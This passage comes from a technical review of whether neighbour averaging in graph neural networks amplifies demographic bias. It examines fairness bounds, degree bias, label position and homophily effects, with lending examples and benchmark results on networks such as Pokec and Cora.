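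The derivation makes two simplifications. It cites the symmetric normalisation of Kipf and Welling but uses weights that add up to 1, as in a plain average. It also leaves out chance differences in how many contacts people have in the other group, which widen the spread within each group. In the simulated network, if everyone has exactly ten contacts, including this extra spread raises the homophily threshold from 0.62 to about 0.65. Neither simplification changes the conclusion for networks as segregated as Pokec.

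In Pokec-n, 95 percent of links join people from the same region and 73 percent join people in the same field of work, according to Jiang and colleagues. In the NBA network, the shares are 72 percent for nationality and 39 percent for salary class. In both networks, then, linked people share the sensitive attribute (region or nationality) more often than the label the model should predict (field of work or salary class).

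*Chasing Fairness in Graphs* (Jiang, Han and colleagues, 2023) presented the method again but no longer listed the theorem among its contributions. It cited Dai and Wang's earlier work for the claim that neighbour averaging amplifies bias.

### Shrinking towards a centre

Lin, Kang and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion in *BeMap* by a different argument, but their proof does not support it as stated. They study a GCN that takes plain averages and has no nonlinear functions, on a random network in which every pair of nodes has the same chance of a link, regardless of group.

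The proof assumes that each node's final representation z is the sum of a fair part, z_t, and a bias residual, z_b. The fair part leads to fair predictions, and all unfairness comes from the residual. Because the model is linear, the same split applies to every earlier layer, so the residuals b can be followed through the network separately. The assumption is only that such a split exists, and it gives no way to compute the split for a trained model.

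Their measure, the distance-based bias, looks at how tightly the residuals of each group cluster:

bias = 1 / E‖bᵢ − μ(i)‖²,

where μ(i) is the centre of the residuals in node i's group and E is the average over all nodes. The reasoning is that if every residual sat exactly at its group's centre, it would work as a label for the group. Theorem 1 then gives the effect of one layer:

E‖b′ᵢ − μ(i)‖² = E[1/dᵢ] · E‖bᵢ − μ(i)‖²,

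where b′ᵢ is the residual after the layer and dᵢ the node's degree. If everybody has ten contacts, the squared distance falls to a tenth and the bias measure rises tenfold. The factor is the average of 1/degree, which depends heavily on people with few links. In a network where half the people have one contact and half have nineteen, the average degree is also ten, but the factor is 0.53.

The inequality printed with the theorem is reversed, probably by mistake. It gives a lower bias measure after the layer, but a smaller distance means a larger reciprocal, and the surrounding text describes amplification.

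The treatment of the group centres is a more serious problem. The theorem holds only if each group's centre stays where it was. Lin and colleagues state that it does, but their appendix proves only that the average over all nodes stays the same. The proof of Theorem 1 then uses a single μ for everyone and relies on deviations from it averaging to zero, which is true of the overall average but not of one group's centre when some of the neighbours belong to the other group.

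On the random network that the theorem assumes, averaging moves the groups' centres closer together and makes the groups harder to tell apart. If every pair has the same chance of a link, a person's contacts are a random sample of the whole population. After one step of averaging over n nodes, a member's new value is, on average, 1/n their own value plus (n − 1)/n the population mean. The distance between the centres shrinks to 1/n of what it was, but the spread shrinks only to about 1/√n, so group separation falls by a factor of √n. With n = 10, a separation of 0.40 becomes 0.13.

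Lemma 2 in the same paper shows that the residuals of all nodes share one centre after a layer if every node has the same mix of the two groups among the nodes it averages. The shared centre is r₀μ₀ + r₁μ₁, where r₀ and r₁ are the shares of the two groups in that mix. Theorem 2 adds that the expected squared distance to this centre shrinks as long as each node averages over at least four nodes, itself included. The same contraction counts as growing bias in Theorem 1, where there are two centres, and as progress towards fairness in Theorem 2, where there is one. The distance-based measure does not account for how far apart the centres are.

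Lin and colleagues conclude in words that message passing amplifies bias when neighbourhoods are unbalanced. This is still right for strongly segregated networks, where the group centres barely move while the spread within each group shrinks. But it follows from the argument about group separation, applied to a network with different link probabilities within and across groups.

### Links that mostly cross between groups

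*Graph Fairness Learning under Distribution Shifts* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) starts from the low-homophily case that follows from the squared condition. Because averaging in that case only swaps the groups' values, Li and colleagues replace homophily with a "sensitive balance degree". A node's sensitive balance degree is the absolute difference between the share of averaged nodes from its own group and the share from the other, which equals |2h − 1|. The network's value, u, is the average over all nodes.

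Their distance measure compares people who have the same true label y. For each such person in group 1, it takes the distance to the most similar person in group 0, judged by averaged features. The largest of these distances is η_y. With m features, group averages μ₁ and μ₀ and variances σ₁² and σ₀² for each feature, Theorem 3.5 gives, for large m and with high probability,

η_y² ≈ m(σ₁² + σ₀²) + m u²(μ₁ − μ₀)².

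The exact statement has an upper and a lower limit, which differ from this expression only by a factor on the first term that approaches 1 as m grows. A further theorem links the distance to fairness:

ΔEO ≤ L₁L₂(η₀ + η₁)/2.

L₁ and L₂ are Lipschitz constants, the largest factors by which the two parts of the model can multiply a difference between inputs. ΔEO here is the equalised odds gap, averaged over the two true labels.

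Averaging over n independent records divides their variance by n, but the formula for η_y² leaves out this division. It therefore overstates the first term in any well-connected network and misses the denoising that makes groups separate. It also adds up imbalances in opposite directions instead of letting them offset each other. Suppose that everyone averages over ten nodes, that half of each group links only within the group, and that the other half links only to the other group. Then u is 0.9, close to its maximum, but the distance between the group centres falls to a tenth of its original value, and everyone in group 1 has nearly the same average as someone in group 0. The formula is a good guide only where most people's neighbourhoods are imbalanced in the same direction.

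The bound on ΔEO is also limited, because a Lipschitz argument restricts the gap in average scores but does little to restrict the gap in decisions. A classifier turns scores into decisions at a cutoff. If all members of group 1 score just above it and all members of group 0 just below, the groups receive opposite decisions even when the distances between them are arbitrarily small.

Li and colleagues developed these results to explain why a model that is fair on one network can be unfair on another. Their Theorem 3.8 shows that ΔEO can increase from the training network to a new one by at most L₂ times the sum of four distances, one for each combination of label and group. Each distance measures how far people in the new network lie from their nearest counterparts in the training network. A lender's model could pass a fairness check in one state and fail it in another where friendships are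 more segregated or the groups' records differ more. Li and colleagues note that the bound is sufficient but not tight.

They tested the role of balance on defendants in the Bail network. They trained models on one community and tested them on two others, whose links they had rearranged to give values of u between 0 and 0.6. Most models had their lowest ΔEO when neighbourhoods were balanced, and ΔEO grew with imbalance. The comparison models tended to become more accurate as more links joined people of the same race, because in these data such people often share a label. The test supports the theory indirectly, since it changed the links but not people's records.

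### Filling in missing records

Averaging over neighbours can also separate groups when it is used to fill in missing data before a model is trained. Subramonian, Chang and Sun (2022), in *On the Discrimination Risk of Mean Aggregation Feature Imputation in Graphs*, note that marginalised groups often have more missing data. They use "discrimination risk" to mean the danger that the filled-in values make such a group look more different from the rest than it really is, and they prove that a higher risk can make a model trained on the completed data more unfair.

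For example, suppose the true average risk score is 0 in district A and 0.4 in district B. In B, the lender has records for only four people in ten, mostly those who had trouble paying, and their average is 0.7. The other six average 0.2. If the lender fills in each missing score with the average of the person's contacts, and people in B know only each other, those six get scores of about 0.7. The average in B then rises from 0.4 to about 0.7, which widens the gap between the districts by about 75% before the GNN runs.

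More contacts do not help, as with the shared errors described earlier, because the known records are a skewed sample. The filled-in values also vary less than real ones, and this alone raises group separation.

### From separate groups to unequal predictions

A distance between groups matters to people only if it changes what the model predicts for them. Kariotakis and Konar start from the other end, with the final representations, and bound how far the average predictions of any two groups can differ. Their result covers any number of groups. Let each group k have an average representation μ_k and a within-group covariance C_k, and let δ be the largest distance between any two group averages. The last layer multiplies a representation by a weight matrix W, adds a constant and applies the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities. For two classes, the largest gap between groups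 in the average probability of the favourable outcome is then at most

(L/√2) · ( ‖W‖δ + 2 max_k √tr(W C_k Wᵀ) ), with L = 1/2.

‖W‖ is the largest factor by which W can lengthen a vector, and the trace (tr) adds up the variances of the scores within a group. The proof bounds the gap between the two groups' average predictions in three steps. It starts with the first group's average prediction and moves to the prediction for that group's average member, then to the prediction for the second group's average member, and finally to the second group's average prediction. The middle step changes the value by at most L‖W‖δ, and each of the other two changes it by at most L times the spread of the scores in that group.

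The spread of scores within a group affects its average prediction because softmax is nonlinear, so averaging the predictions doesn't generally give the prediction for the average score. Suppose the scores in two groups both average −2, where a score of 0 corresponds to a probability of one half. In group A everyone scores −2, and in group B half the people score −6 and half score +2. The average probability is 0.12 in group A and 0.44 in group B. With a cutoff at one half, the lender approves nobody in A and half of B, although δ is zero.

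This is why the bound includes two sources of bias, the distance between group averages and the covariance within groups. For a regression model, which predicts a number without a nonlinear function at the end, the second source disappears and the gap is at most ‖W‖δ. Kariotakis and Konar also treat link prediction, where the model estimates the probability that two people are linked and the gap compares pairs within a group with pairs across groups. There the bound depends on δ and on the spread within every group, with weights that depend on the group sizes. Earlier bounds for link prediction covered only the raw score, before the model converts it into a probability.

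For classification, they proved that their bound is at least as tight as the one behind FairGAT, an earlier fairness method for attention networks, whenever the network has at least as many nodes as classes. The spread term in the FairGAT bound grows with the square root of the number of nodes, and in a network the size of Pokec-n it multiplies the largest deviation from a group's average by about 516.

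The new bound can still be very loose. With two classes and a single score, it simplifies to (D + 2S)/4, where D is the distance between the average scores and S is the larger of the spreads within the groups. For the two groups with an average of −2, the bound is 2.0, while the true gap is 0.32 and no gap in probability can exceed 1. If two groups have the same distribution of scores with a spread of 1, the true gap is zero but the bound is 0.5. The bound reaches zero only if everyone receives the same score. Kariotakis and Konar found something close to this in a link prediction experiment. After equalising the group averages, they also penalised spread within groups, and the gap reached zero only when the model could hardly tell links from non-links.

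The bound limits the gap in average probabilities, not the gap in yes-or-no decisions that ΔSP measures. Kariotakis and Konar note that the two gaps are equal if the model makes each decision at random according to its probability, which deployed classifiers do not do. If everyone in one group has a probability of 0.49, everyone in the other has 0.51, and the cutoff is 0.5, the gap in probabilities is 0.02 and ΔSP is 1.

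More spread raises this bound, whereas in the theorems about random networks less spread means more bias. The last layer's weight can reconcile the two results. In the segregated example, averaging reduces both the distance between the groups and the spread within them, and if the weight stays at 1, the bound falls from 0.60 to 0.24. But averaging also shrinks the differences that help to predict the label, so training will probably increase the weight to compensate. If the weight grows until the scores have a spread of 1 again, the distance between the groups' scores is 1.01 and the bound rises to 0.75. The bound then depends on separation relative to spread, as bias did in the random networks. Because the bound takes the final representations as given, it applies equally to a model that never uses the graph, and it cannot show on its own that message passing made anything worse.

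### Why none of these bounds limits the error gap

The results for random networks assume that links arise independently and that features are independent once the group is known, and each theorem covers either one averaging step or a linear model. Under these simplifications, they share the main conclusion that averaging separates groups when neighbourhoods are lopsided enough and people have enough contacts. The earlier example, with its cutoff of 0.5, shows how the measures compare.

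| | No averaging | Nine of ten from own group | Six of ten from own group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group separation | 0.40 | 1.01 | 0.25 |
| Upper bound on mutual information | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Distance-based bias | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Bound on the parity gap, weight of 1 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Bound on the parity gap, weight rescaled | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Error gap | 15.2 points | 25.6 points | 6.4 points |

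Group separation, the information bound and the rescaled parity bound move in the same direction as the error gap here. But none of these measures includes the cutoff, and that example showed that a higher cutoff can reverse the effect of averaging on the error gap.

The proofs mostly leave out the labels as well. Separation depends on how representations are distributed within each group, while errors depend on how representations relate to the true labels. Suppose the scores have the same distribution in both groups, half of each group would repay, and the lender approves the higher-scoring half of each group. In group A, these are exactly the people who would repay. In group B, the scores are unrelated to repayment, perhaps because the records there are poor. Group separation, mutual information and ΔSP are all zero, but the lender makes no mistakes in A and is wrong about half the people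 in B.

Averaging over neighbours can also improve predictions for both groups. If nearly everyone in one district would repay a loan and nearly everyone in another would default, averaging within districts makes the groups easy to tell apart.

The bound from Li and colleagues uses labels, since equalised odds compares people who share a true label. Even when the equalised odds gap is zero, error rates can still differ if the groups differ in how many people would repay. If a model refuses 10 percent of repayers and approves 50 percent of defaulters in both groups, its equalised odds gap is zero. But if 80 percent of group A and 20 percent of group B would repay, the model is wrong about 18 percent of A and 42 percent of B.

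## Proofs and tests of unequal error rates

Other researchers bound or measure prediction errors directly instead of the distance between groups. They usually sort nodes by their position in the network: how many links they have, how far they are from a training node, or how mixed their neighbours' labels are. An error gap between positions leads to one between, say, men and women only if men and women tend to occupy different positions.

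### Nodes with few links

GNNs often classify nodes with many links more accurately than nodes with few, a pattern known as degree bias. Subramonian and colleagues surveyed 38 papers about it and found eleven different explanations. The most common, given in 21 papers, is that a node with few links gets too little information from its neighbours, or too much noise. Another, given in seven, is that well-connected nodes dominate training. Some explanations conflict. One, given in three papers, is that well-connected nodes cluster more tightly around the centre of their class, while another, given in one paper, is that their representations vary more.

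Only three of the 38 papers link a node's degree to its error mathematically. One, by Ma, Shah and colleagues, studies random networks and gives a threshold for when averaging helps. Subramonian and colleagues object that as such a network grows, all nodes of a class come to have nearly the same degree. The model therefore cannot represent a network that includes both a celebrity and someone with one friend.

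Their own theory takes the links and labels as fixed and treats only the features as random. For a test node of class c, let D be the model's score for some other class minus its score for c, so the model prefers the wrong class when D is above 0. Theorem 1 states that if D is negative on average, then

P(D > 0) ≤ 1/(1 + R), where R = (average of D)² / (variance of D).

R is large when a node's typical score is far from the boundary between the classes, relative to how much the score varies. The model is wrong at most half the time if R is 1, and at most a tenth of the time if R is 9. The bound holds for any model, including one that ignores the graph.

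Theorem 2 gives a lower limit for R in a GNN that takes plain averages, has no nonlinear functions between its layers and uses separate weights for information from each distance l, from 0 (the node itself) to L:

R ≥ (Σ βₗ)² / (M(L + 1) Σ αₗ).

Here αₗ is the collision probability for random walks of l steps, and M is an upper bound on the variance of a single node's score. βₗ, called prediction homogeneity, is the average of D over the nodes where such walks end. βₗ is strongly negative if the model would correctly put most of the surrounding nodes in class c.

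With one layer, the collision probability is 1 for the node's own features and 1/degree for its neighbours'. The lower limit for R is then proportional to 1/(1 + 1/degree), a factor of 0.50 for a node with one link and 0.91 for a node with ten. The table uses a value of 4 for (Σ βₗ)²/(2M) at every node. Its last column shows the error rate if scores are normally distributed and R equals its lower limit.

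| Links | Degree factor | R is at least | Bound on the error rate | Error rate with a bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 33% | 7.9% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 2.7 | 27% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 3.6 | 22% | 2.8% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 4.0 | 20% | 2.3% |

Most of the improvement comes with the first few links, because adding neighbours does not reduce the noise in the node's own features. The kind of neighbours can matter as much as their number, since a node with one link has the same bound as a node with ten if its prediction homogeneity is 35 percent stronger.

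Subramonian and colleagues present this as a proof that nodes with many links tend to have a lower probability of misclassification, but it compares only upper limits on that probability. A node with one link has a higher upper limit, but its actual error rate could still be lower than that of a node with many links. They acknowledge that a matching lower limit would need further assumptions about how the scores vary. The theory also assumes that features are independent once the classes are known, which is false if a whole neighbourhood shares an error.

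The condition that D is negative on average, called generalising in expectation, excludes some of the people who matter most for fairness. Suppose a reliable borrower's contacts mostly look like defaulters, so her average score is one unit on the wrong side of the boundary. If her score is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the model is wrong about her 84 percent of the time. If she has more contacts of the same kind and the standard deviation falls to 0.5, the model is wrong 98 percent of the time.

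Tests on eight real networks are consistent with this. In six of them, linked nodes mostly share a label, and nodes with many links generally had a lower test loss, the penalty a model receives for wrong or unconfident predictions. In the other two, chameleon and squirrel, linked nodes mostly have different labels, and well-connected nodes had no such advantage. In Citeseer, a citation network like Cora, the papers with the fewest links are concentrated in a few classes, so some of the difference in loss by degree may come from those classes being harder to predict.

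Degree can also affect how quickly a model learns. Symmetric normalisation gives well-connected nodes larger representations, and Theorem 4 shows that under it the most a node's loss can change in one training step grows with the square root of its degree. Other things being equal, this limit is ten times higher for a node with 100 links than for a node with one. Subramonian and colleagues confirmed that the loss on poorly connected nodes falls more slowly at first under this normalisation. Under plain averaging and attention, the loss curves for poorly connected and well-connected nodes in Citeseer overlapped for about the first 20 passes over the training data. With enough training, all three kinds of model reached their maximum training accuracy, often close to 100 percent, so the slower start matters mainly if training stops early, as it may on very large networks.

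Two later papers found degree bias in other kinds of model. *Mitigating Degree Bias in Graph Representation Learning with Learnable Structural Augmentation* (2025) reports that a graph transformer, which relies on attention, misclassified poorly connected nodes more often in two networks of Amazon products. *Mitigating the Structural Bias in Graph Adversarial Defenses* (2025) reports that GNNs designed to withstand deliberate tampering with the network show a similar or stronger bias on Cora and Citeseer, where most nodes have few links.

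In *Subgroup Generalization and Fairness of Graph Neural Networks*, Ma, Deng and Mei (2021) reached a different result on the same kind of data. They sorted test nodes into five equal groups by each of four centrality measures, including degree. For most combinations of model and network, accuracy showed no clear trend across the groups. The two results can both be right, because loss also depends on the model's confidence and can improve with degree while accuracy stays the same. Ma, Deng and Mei concluded that a node's position relative to the training nodes matters more than its overall position in the network.

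### Distance from the training nodes

Their theory covers GNNs that first average features over a neighbourhood and then pass the result to an ordinary neural network. For any subgroup of test nodes, it takes each member's distance to the nearest training node, measured between averaged features, and calls the largest of these distances ε. With high probability, the subgroup's error rate is at most

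training error + cKε + a term that grows with ε and shrinks with more training nodes + further terms that shrink with more training nodes.

The training error also counts training nodes that the model classified correctly by only a small margin. K is the number of classes, and c limits how fast the probability of each label can change as the averaged features change. With two classes and c = 0.1, the term cKε adds 10 percentage points for a subgroup at distance 0.5 and 40 points for one at distance 2. Adding training nodes reduces this term only if they lie closer to the subgroup.

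The result needs several assumptions:

- Labels are independent of each other once the averaged features are known, and their probabilities change smoothly with those features.
- Each training node has the same number of the subgroup's members near it, and no member is near two training nodes.
- For a model with random weights, the expected loss on the subgroup is unlikely to be much higher than on the training nodes.
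- Features and weights stay within fixed limits as the training set grows.

The second assumption is the most restrictive for questions about demographic groups. If all members of a minority are clustered near two or three training nodes, the other training nodes have no members near them and the assumption fails. Ma, Deng and Mei note that it would be enough for most members to have close training nodes in about the right proportion, but such a minority would not meet that condition either. Because ε is the largest distance in the subgroup, one isolated member can determine the bound for the whole group.

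They tested the prediction on three citation networks, Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed. Each of 40 trials used 20 randomly chosen training papers per class and 1,000 test papers, which they sorted into five equal groups by how far their averaged features were from those of the training papers. For four types of GNN, accuracy fell as distance grew on all three networks, except for APPNP (a model based on personalised PageRank) on Cora. The trend was similar when they measured distance as the number of links on the shortest path to a training paper.

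The MLP baseline also lost accuracy with distance from the training nodes, although it does not use the links. Ma, Deng and Mei suspected that this happens because linked papers have similar features, so papers far from the training nodes in the graph also differ from them in content. When they added independent noise to the features, the MLP's decline disappeared on Cora and Pubmed and became weaker on Citeseer, while the GNNs' decline remained. This fits their explanation, because averaging over neighbours cancels much of the noise and restores the similarity between nearby nodes. Since the MLP also has an accuracy gap between near and far nodes, only the part of a GNN's gap that exceeds the MLP's could come from message passing.

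Su and Wu (2024), in *On the Topology Awareness and Generalization Performance of Graph Neural Networks*, extended the idea to any measure of distance in the graph, such as the number of links on the shortest path. Their central quantity, distortion (α), measures how faithfully distances between representations reproduce distances in the graph, with a value of 1 meaning perfect proportion. Like the earlier limit, their Theorem 1 shows that a subgroup's expected loss exceeds the training loss by at most an amount proportional to α times the subgroup's distance from the training nodes.

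Theorem 2 ranks two subgroups by expected loss. For some constant δ, the subgroup farther from the training nodes has at least as high an expected loss as the other whenever its distance is at least αδ times as large. If αδ is 2, a subgroup four links away has at least as high an expected loss as one two links away, but the theorem does not cover a subgroup three links away. If α falls so that αδ is 1.5, it covers that subgroup too. Su and Wu conclude that a GNN that reproduces distances more faithfully treats subgroups more unequally. However, they prove only that some δ exists. In a finite network, a large enough δ satisfies the theorem trivially, because no subgroup is then far enough away to meet the condition. The support for the ranking therefore comes from their experiments.

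In one test, Su and Wu trained four kinds of GNN on 30 random training sets with five nodes per class, and compared the ten sets farthest from the rest of the network with the ten closest. On Cora, a GCN's accuracy was 65.4 percent with the distant sets and 71.4 percent with the close ones. On Citeseer, it was 59.7 percent and 62.9 percent. These differences are between whole training sets, but Su and Wu also found that, for a given training set, nodes closer to it received better predictions.

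### Which nodes have labels

Han, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Label Position Bias in Graph Neural Networks*, argue that shortest-path distance to a labelled node is too crude a measure because it ignores how many labelled nodes are nearby. Their label proximity score adds up the personalised PageRank values between a node and all training nodes. This value is high if many short paths connect two nodes. On Cora and Citeseer, nodes with higher scores usually received better predictions, and the trend was more consistent than for degree or shortest-path distance.

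A more consistent trend does not necessarily mean a bigger gap. Han and colleagues divided the test nodes into up to seven groups by each measure and calculated the average difference between the groups' accuracies and the overall accuracy, weighted by group size. The table gives the results in percentage points.

| | By label proximity | By degree | By shortest path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label propagation, Cora | 10.8 | 8.9 | 5.6 |
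| GCN, Cora | 4.9 | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| APPNP, Cora | 5.0 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| Label propagation, Citeseer | 22.8 | 12.0 | 5.1 |
| GCN, Citeseer | 2.3 | 4.7 | 3.0 |
| APPNP, Citeseer | 3.4 | 5.0 | 3.2 |

In three of the four rows for GNNs, accuracy differs more by degree than by label proximity. Label proximity is clearly the better measure only for label propagation, which depends entirely on where the labels are. The differences also shrank when Han and colleagues labelled 60 percent of the nodes, because nearly every test node then had a labelled node within two links.

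To reduce the bias, they computed a new connection matrix that gives every node the same label proximity score. On Cora, this raised a GCN's accuracy from 70.7 to 76.6 percent with five training papers per class, but made almost no difference with 60 percent of the papers labelled. With 20 papers per class, the average deviation between groups fell from 4.9 to 3.6 points.

The position of the labelled nodes also affects where a model draws the line between classes. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021) call this problem topology imbalance in *Topology-Imbalance Learning for Semi-Supervised Node Classification*. Suppose two classes have 20 training nodes each, but class 1's lie in the middle of their class and many of class 2's lie near the border with class 1. The influence of class 2 then spreads across the border, and the model assigns some members of class 1 to class 2 even though both classes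 have the same number of labels.

Chen, Lin and colleagues give each training node a conflict score, which is high if the node mainly influences parts of the graph that training nodes of other classes also influence strongly. Over 50 random training sets for Cora, the total conflict score had a correlation of −0.618 with a GCN's performance, so it accounts for a little under 40 percent of the variation. Giving less weight to training nodes with high conflict scores raised the GCN's performance on Cora only slightly, from 79.1 to 79.8.

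Sun, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Position-aware Structure Learning for Graph Topology-imbalance*, trace the damage to two causes. A labelled node may be too many links away for the model's layers to reach, or it may be reachable only along a narrow path where its information mixes with that of many irrelevant nodes. They trained a GCN on an artificial network of 3,000 nodes in four classes, with ten random choices of labelled nodes. Accuracy differed by up to 15.42 percent between the choices. When they kept the labelled nodes fixed and varied the links, accuracy differed by up to 26.26 percent.

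Labels act through the shared weights, so a node many links away from every labelled node can still be close to one in the sense of Ma, Deng and Mei. Path length matters mostly because nearby nodes tend to be similar. It should therefore predict errors less well on networks where linked nodes often differ. Han and colleagues found it less reliable on Citeseer, where linked papers share a class less often than on Cora.

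Ma, Deng and Mei tested what happens when the choice of training nodes favours one class. They again took 20 training nodes per class, but chose mainly central nodes for one "dominant" class and mainly peripheral nodes for the others. They then compared the number of false positives for each class, meaning nodes wrongly assigned to it, with the number under an evenly drawn training set. False positives for the dominant class rose much more in the GNNs than in the MLP. After averaging, more test nodes lie close to the central training nodes, and the model tends to give them the same label.

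The same could happen in lending if the known defaulters are well connected, such as shopkeepers who trade with much of the district, and the known repayers are not. A GNN would then misclassify a larger number of reliable people as defaulters, mainly the shopkeepers' customers and people who resemble them.

Choosing which nodes to label can reduce such differences. Su and Wu picked training nodes one at a time, always adding the node farthest from those already chosen. They labeled 0.5 percent of the nodes in each network and measured the largest accuracy gap between groups at different distances from the training set. For a GCN on Cora, their method raised accuracy from 37.1 percent with random selection to 49.0 percent and reduced the gap from 13.2 to 8.2 points. On a network of computer scientists linked by joint papers, the gap for a GCN fell only from 16.2 to 14.3 points. A lender has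 less freedom to choose its labels, because it learns whether people repay only by lending to them.

### Mixed neighbours

Several researchers found that GNNs do worse on nodes whose neighbourhoods are unusual for the network, such as a paper that mostly cites other fields in a network where papers mostly cite their own field. One explanation is that such nodes are rare in the training data. Another is that averaging over neighbours with different labels destroys information the model needs, even if such neighbourhoods are common.

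Ness, Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026), in *Disentangling Homophily and Rarity*, tried to separate the effects of homophily and rarity in a preregistered study of six GNNs and an MLP on five networks, with 30 training runs for each combination. In two of the networks, most neighbours share a label, so nodes with mixed neighbours are rare. In the other three, nodes surrounded by their own class are rare. If rarity were the cause, error should be higher on the rare nodes in all five networks.

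The rare group did worse in the first two networks with every model. On Pubmed, this group was the 13.7 percent of papers that share a class with fewer than a quarter of their neighbours. Results varied in the other three networks. On a network of Amazon products, the rare group did better than average with every model. On another, much of its apparent disadvantage came from containing more members of difficult classes. Ness and colleagues also rewired the networks without changing any node's degree and tested already trained models on them. Giving nodes more neighbours of their own class always helped, even where nodes with many such neighbours were rare, so mixed neighbours seem to be a problem in themselves.

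The comparison with the MLP, which ignores links, supports this. On both networks where most neighbours share a label, the MLP had a smaller gap between the rare group and the whole test set, and it did better on the rare group's papers than any GNN. On the other three networks, the MLP's gap was small and the GNNs' gaps varied, so averaging is not always a disadvantage.

Even when a model misclassifies such a node, the information needed to classify it correctly may have survived averaging. Ness and colleagues froze the GNNs' representations and retrained only the last part of each model, giving more weight to groups that were doing badly. The results were clear enough to interpret in 17 of the 30 combinations of model and network. Retraining only the final layer achieved more than 70 percent of the gain from retraining the whole model in eight of those 17, and retraining a slightly larger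 part did so in 13. The information was often still there, but the original model had drawn its boundary to suit the typical node. Improving predictions for the rare group often made them worse for other nodes.

A similar problem affects rare classes. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Geometric Imbalance in Semi-Supervised Node Classification*, measure how far a node's representation lies from the centre of its own class, relative to the distances between class centres. On Cora, training with few examples of some classes spread out the GNN's representations of those classes and moved them closer to the others, but it barely changed an MLP's representations. In a lending network where few people default, the GNN would be less certain about defaulters than about repayers. Whether this affects one demographic group more than another depends on how defaults are distributed between groups.

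### From position to demographic groups

When a model makes more errors at some positions in a graph than at others, the resulting error gap between demographic groups is proportional to how differently the groups are distributed across those positions. Suppose a model is wrong about 30 percent of people with one or two links and 15 percent of everyone else. If 60 percent of group B and 20 percent of group A have one or two links, the model is wrong about 24 percent of B and 18 percent of A. This 6-point gap is the 15-point difference in error rates between positions times the 40-point difference in shares. If the shares were equal, the two groups would have the same error rate, however strong the degree bias.

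The other features of a group's position can widen this gap or reverse it. If members of B have few links but their contacts almost all share their label, the error rates for B might be 20 and 10 percent instead of 30 and 15. The model would be wrong about only 16 percent of B, a smaller share than in group A. A group's average degree alone therefore does not predict whether a GNN will have a higher error rate for that group. The location of labelled nodes also matters. If a bank has rarely lent in one district, it knows little about who repays there, and residents will tend to be far from any labelled borrower in the graph.

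Loveland and Koutra (2024), in *Unveiling the Impact of Local Homophily on GNN Fairness*, connect position and demography directly. They consider two people with the same true label but different sensitive attributes, whose training data link label and attribute perfectly, as when every labelled repayer is a man and every labelled defaulter a woman. Both have d neighbours, of whom a share x have the same label as they do, while the share in the network as a whole is h. The model's average scores for the correct label then differ between the two people by an amount proportional to

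(1 + d(2x − 1)) / (1 + d(2h − 1)).

Loveland and Koutra conclude that the difference grows as x moves away from h in either direction, and that it disappears when x equals h. Their formula gives a different picture. With ten neighbours and h = 0.8, it gives these values, where 1 is the difference for two people with typical neighbourhoods:

| Share of neighbours with the same label (x) | 1 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0 |
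|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative difference in scores | 1.57 | 1 | 0 | −0.71 | −1.29 |

Two people with the same label and typical neighbourhoods can receive different scores because the model has learned to use the sensitive attribute. The difference disappears when their neighbours are slightly mixed, then reverses as the neighbours become more mixed, favouring the group that was at a disadvantage. The formula has no separate term for sensitive homophily, so it does not show what happens when people share a group with their neighbours more often than they share a label.

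Loveland and Koutra built three networks of real people for their experiments. The first contains 11,758 workers on the crowdsourcing platform Toloka. The task is to predict which workers were banned, and the sensitive attribute is whether their dominant language is English. The second contains 7,016 Facebook users at a US university, labelled by field of study, and the third contains 69,949 Pokec users, labelled by occupation. Gender is the sensitive attribute in both. Loveland and Koutra varied how much the neighbourhoods of the test nodes differed from those of the training nodes. Unfairness rose by up to 24 percent on these networks, and by up to 30 percent when they also rewired links to create larger differences. It rose most for people with mixed neighbours in networks where most neighbours share a label, the same kind of node on which Ness and colleagues found that GNNs did worse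 than an MLP.

Loveland and Koutra measured unfairness by the statistical parity gap. Their results show that predictions depended more on gender or language when neighbourhoods were unusual, but not whether the model was wrong more often about one gender or language group. Ma, Deng and Mei measured accuracy, and their bound applies to any group, including one defined by gender, but their tests grouped papers by their position in the graph and so did not compare accuracy between genders.

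## Experiments that switch neighbour averaging on and off

According to the proofs, averaging over neighbours makes groups easier to tell apart when a network is segregated. To test this, researchers compare two otherwise identical models, one trained with averaging and one without, which is usually the MLP baseline. Each model learns its own weights, so the comparison reflects both what averaging does to the inputs and how training adapts to it.

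### How much the representations reveal about the group

Lin and colleagues trained a two-layer MLP and a two-layer GCN of the same size on Pokec-z to predict users' field of work from features that excluded region, the sensitive attribute. When each model had reached its best performance, they froze its first layer and used logistic regression, a simple linear model, to try to predict each user's region from that layer's output.

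Lin and colleagues sorted the users into ten bands by the share of their contacts who live in the larger region. The classifier put everyone in the larger region when it used the MLP's descriptions, even people whose contacts all live in the smaller one. It was much more accurate about people whose contacts mostly live in the smaller region when it used the GCN's descriptions. In the bands where most contacts live in the larger region, "larger region" is nearly always the right answer, so the test can hardly distinguish the two models there.

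The test is too coarse to establish their conclusion that the MLP's representations have little to do with region. The larger region has 1.84 times as many users as the smaller one, so a classifier needs fairly strong evidence to assign a user to the smaller region. If the group separation in the MLP's output were 0.2, the best possible classifier would still assign more than 99 percent of the smaller region's users to the larger one. By the earlier arithmetic, one step of averaging in Pokec-z could raise a separation of 0.2 to about 0.8, and the classifier would then correctly identify about 37 percent of the smaller region's users. The experiment therefore fits the idea that averaging amplifies a weak signal already present in the features. It also measures only how much information about region a classifier can recover from the first layer, and the final predictions may use little of that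 information.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *FairSIN*, measured how much people's features reveal about their group before and after a single step of neighbour averaging, without training a GNN. They fitted one predictor of the sensitive attribute to the raw features and another to the raw features plus the average of the neighbours' features. On average, the second predictor gave a higher probability to a person's true group. This also held when they first altered the features to hide the group, although the altered features revealed much less overall.

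They also prove that this step raises the predictor's average margin, which is its score for the right group minus its score for the wrong one. Neighbours from a person's own group add to the margin and the others subtract from it, so if a share p of the neighbours come from the person's own group, the step multiplies the margin by 1 + p − (1 − p) = 2p.

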